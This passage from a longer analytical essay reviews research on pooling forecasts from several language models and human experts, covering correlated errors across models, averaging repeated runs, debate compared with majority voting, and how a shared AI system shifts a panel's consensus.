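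Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round spread and disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than final-round spread. The evidence supports this comparison, but neither sign is reliable. Disagreement between models is a reason for concern, but their agreement is little reassurance, because they can share an error or both differ widely from human experts. On the ransom question, most personas on both models shared the same misreading. In the ice-sheet study, both models put the contribution to sea level by 2050 under strong warming at about 65 millimetres, while the human experts' median was 120.

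*VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between model judges to check steps in a chain of reasoning. Three judges score each step separately. The method accepts a step scored 0.7 by all three but rejects one scored 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, although both average 0.7.

### Do different models make different errors?

Using models from several companies should help, but less than one might expect, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models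 from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore not solve the problem.

Part of this overlap arises because some wrong answers are especially plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer. The correction is useful for finding unusually similar pairs of models. The cause of the overlap doesn't affect a panel's accuracy, however, because a vote can't remove an error that most members share.

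A test of Colombian law illustrates how shared errors can weaken a panel of language models. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the votes alone did not show which one.

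*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a forecasting tournament about new business ventures in which every combination of models, humans or both also did worse than the best single model. Both comparisons somewhat favour the single model, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results, whereas an analyst would have to choose it in advance.

When forecast errors are measured against outcomes, they can be highly correlated even if the forecasters' judgments share no error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 resolved questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If that were the *r* in the earlier formula for correlated errors, three models would count as only 1.2 independent evaluators. But Spiro subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from each forecast, and the outcome is the same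 for all three models. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%, and two forecasters miss that figure by independent errors of about 10 points. Their errors against the outcome would have a correlation of 0.96.

All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7, 12 and 14 points on average, so pooling their estimates would leave a bias of about 11 points.

### More runs or more models?

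A language model can give a different answer each time it runs, and averaging removes that variation. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 with web search lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. If each run equals the model's typical answer plus independent noise with variance *v*, the expected score for the average of *n* runs is

*B* + *v*/*n*

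where *B* is the score of the typical answer. The two results imply that *v* is about 0.011 and *B* about 0.141. Ten runs thus achieve 90% of the possible gain, and a million more would improve the score by only about 0.001. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports the same pattern, with a sharp improvement from one run to five and a modest one from five to fifteen.

A different model can reduce *B* itself. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to allocate five forecasts per question when choosing from five models. The best team used two forecasts from a model with extra training in forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was third in individual accuracy, but its forecasts differed most from the others'. Excluding it lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where constant answers of 50% score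 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other.

The researchers, who work at the forecasting company Mantic, used the same 113 questions to choose the best of 101 possible teams and to measure its score. They give no confidence intervals, so the exact ranking may not hold on new questions.

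### Debate or a simple vote

Several methods let models read and criticize one another's answers. Much of the benefit may come from having several answers rather than from the debate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the two effects on reasoning and knowledge tests, and found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the improvement others had credited to debate. Voting raised average accuracy from 72% to 77% in one set of results and from 62% to 72% in another. Voting works here because repeated runs often make different mistakes, unlike the models in the Colombian law test.

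Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, ran a similar comparison for forecasts. Groups of three models answered 202 resolved questions independently, then received one another's forecasts and reasons and answered again. The group forecast was the median. The table gives the average log score, where lower is better:

| Group | Information | Independent | After deliberation | *p*-value |
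|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation improved the mixed groups' score by about 4% but did not improve the copies' score. This fits the idea that a second copy adds little, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four results is statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the stricter threshold that statisticians often use for four tests. The extra information didn't improve the independent forecasts, so the experiment couldn't show whether models benefit from pooling facts. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), cites other work in which giving each model different evidence reduced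 herding and led to more substantial revisions.

Instead of debating, models can influence one another according to their tested accuracy. *Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applies DeGroot's repeated averaging to prediction models owned by different parties. Each party tests the other models on its own past cases that most resemble the new one, then trusts each model in inverse proportion to its squared error. With enough data, the resulting influence weights approach the best possible ones if the models' errors are independent and unbiased. The method combines consensus with performance weighting, but a panel on AI catastrophe has no similar past cases to test the models on.

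### When human evaluators consult the same AI system

Language models can also influence a panel whose members are all human. Suppose that five equally accurate evaluators with independent errors each consult the same AI system, which is as accurate as they are, and move halfway to its answer. Each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error variance of their average rises from 0.20 to 0.30 because all five answers now share the system's error.

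Spiro looked for this kind of influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but both were moving toward the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant effect of the models. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out.

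Influence can also run in both directions, when an AI system learns from people's opinions and its output then changes those opinions. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such a system to DeGroot's model. Its output *a* changes from round to round according to

*a*(new) = *ρa* + (1 − *ρ*) × (*α₁x₁* + *α₂x₂* + … + *αₙxₙ*)

The training weight *αⱼ* is the share of person *j*'s opinion in the system's data, and *ρ* is how much of its previous output the system keeps. A low *ρ* means fast updating. Each person then combines the system's output with the opinions of the people they trust:

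*xᵢ*(new) = (1 − *βᵢ*) × (*wᵢ₁x₁* + … + *wᵢₙxₙ*) + *βᵢa*

where *βᵢ* is person *i*'s reliance on the system. Everyone still reaches a consensus, and it's still a weighted average of the initial opinions, but the system has changed the weights. Acemoglu and colleagues measure success by how close the consensus comes to the equal-weight average, which is the best estimate in their model because everyone starts with equally good information.

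In the hub network with E as the hub, the consensus without AI is 45.5% and the equal-weight average is 19.4%. Suppose that everyone now gives the AI system a weight of 0.3, and that its first output summarizes the initial opinions:

| Share of previous output kept (*ρ*) | Consensus with equal training weights | Consensus with 80% of training weight on E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 47.0% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 47.4% |
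| 0.9 | 25.2% | 48.9% |

A slow system preserves the opinions people held before they influenced one another, much as a written record of first-round answers would. This reduces E's influence and brings the consensus closer to 19.4% if the training weights are equal, but it prolongs the skew if they are skewed. A fast system mostly repeats the panel's current opinions, which already reflect deference to E.

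In the main theorem, people belong to a majority or a minority and listen more to their own group, but the AI's designer doesn't know how segregated the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, essentially no choice of training weights improves the consensus in every situation the designer considers possible, whereas a range of choices does if it updates more slowly. A fast system can still help in a particular network, as the equal-weight column shows, but its designer can't be sure of that in advance.

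The consensus also depends on how the training data represent the two groups. If the majority makes up 75% of the people, it has between 75% and 90% of the influence without AI, depending on segregation. An AI system that gives the majority more than 90% of the training weight always makes the consensus worse, and the harm grows with segregation. When people rely only lightly on the system, giving the minority more than half the training weight improves the consensus at moderate levels of segregation. It makes the consensus worse when the groups mix freely, because it overcorrects, and also when they hardly talk.

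Acemoglu and colleagues prove that separate AI systems for separate topics give better results. Each system learns only from the group with first-hand information on its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. These systems improve the consensus on every topic compared with having no AI, and replacing them with one general system makes the consensus worse on at least one topic. The proof assumes that the designer knows which group is informed about each topic, and that the other group starts out knowing nothing about it. Acemoglu and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

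A Delphi facilitator who uses a language model to draft the summaries between rounds, as the MIT and Queensland researchers did, could try a version of this without training a model. On a cyberattack panel, the language model could summarize the malware specialists' reasoning about the malware step and the network defenders' reasoning about the detection step, using the answers each group gave before reading any summary.
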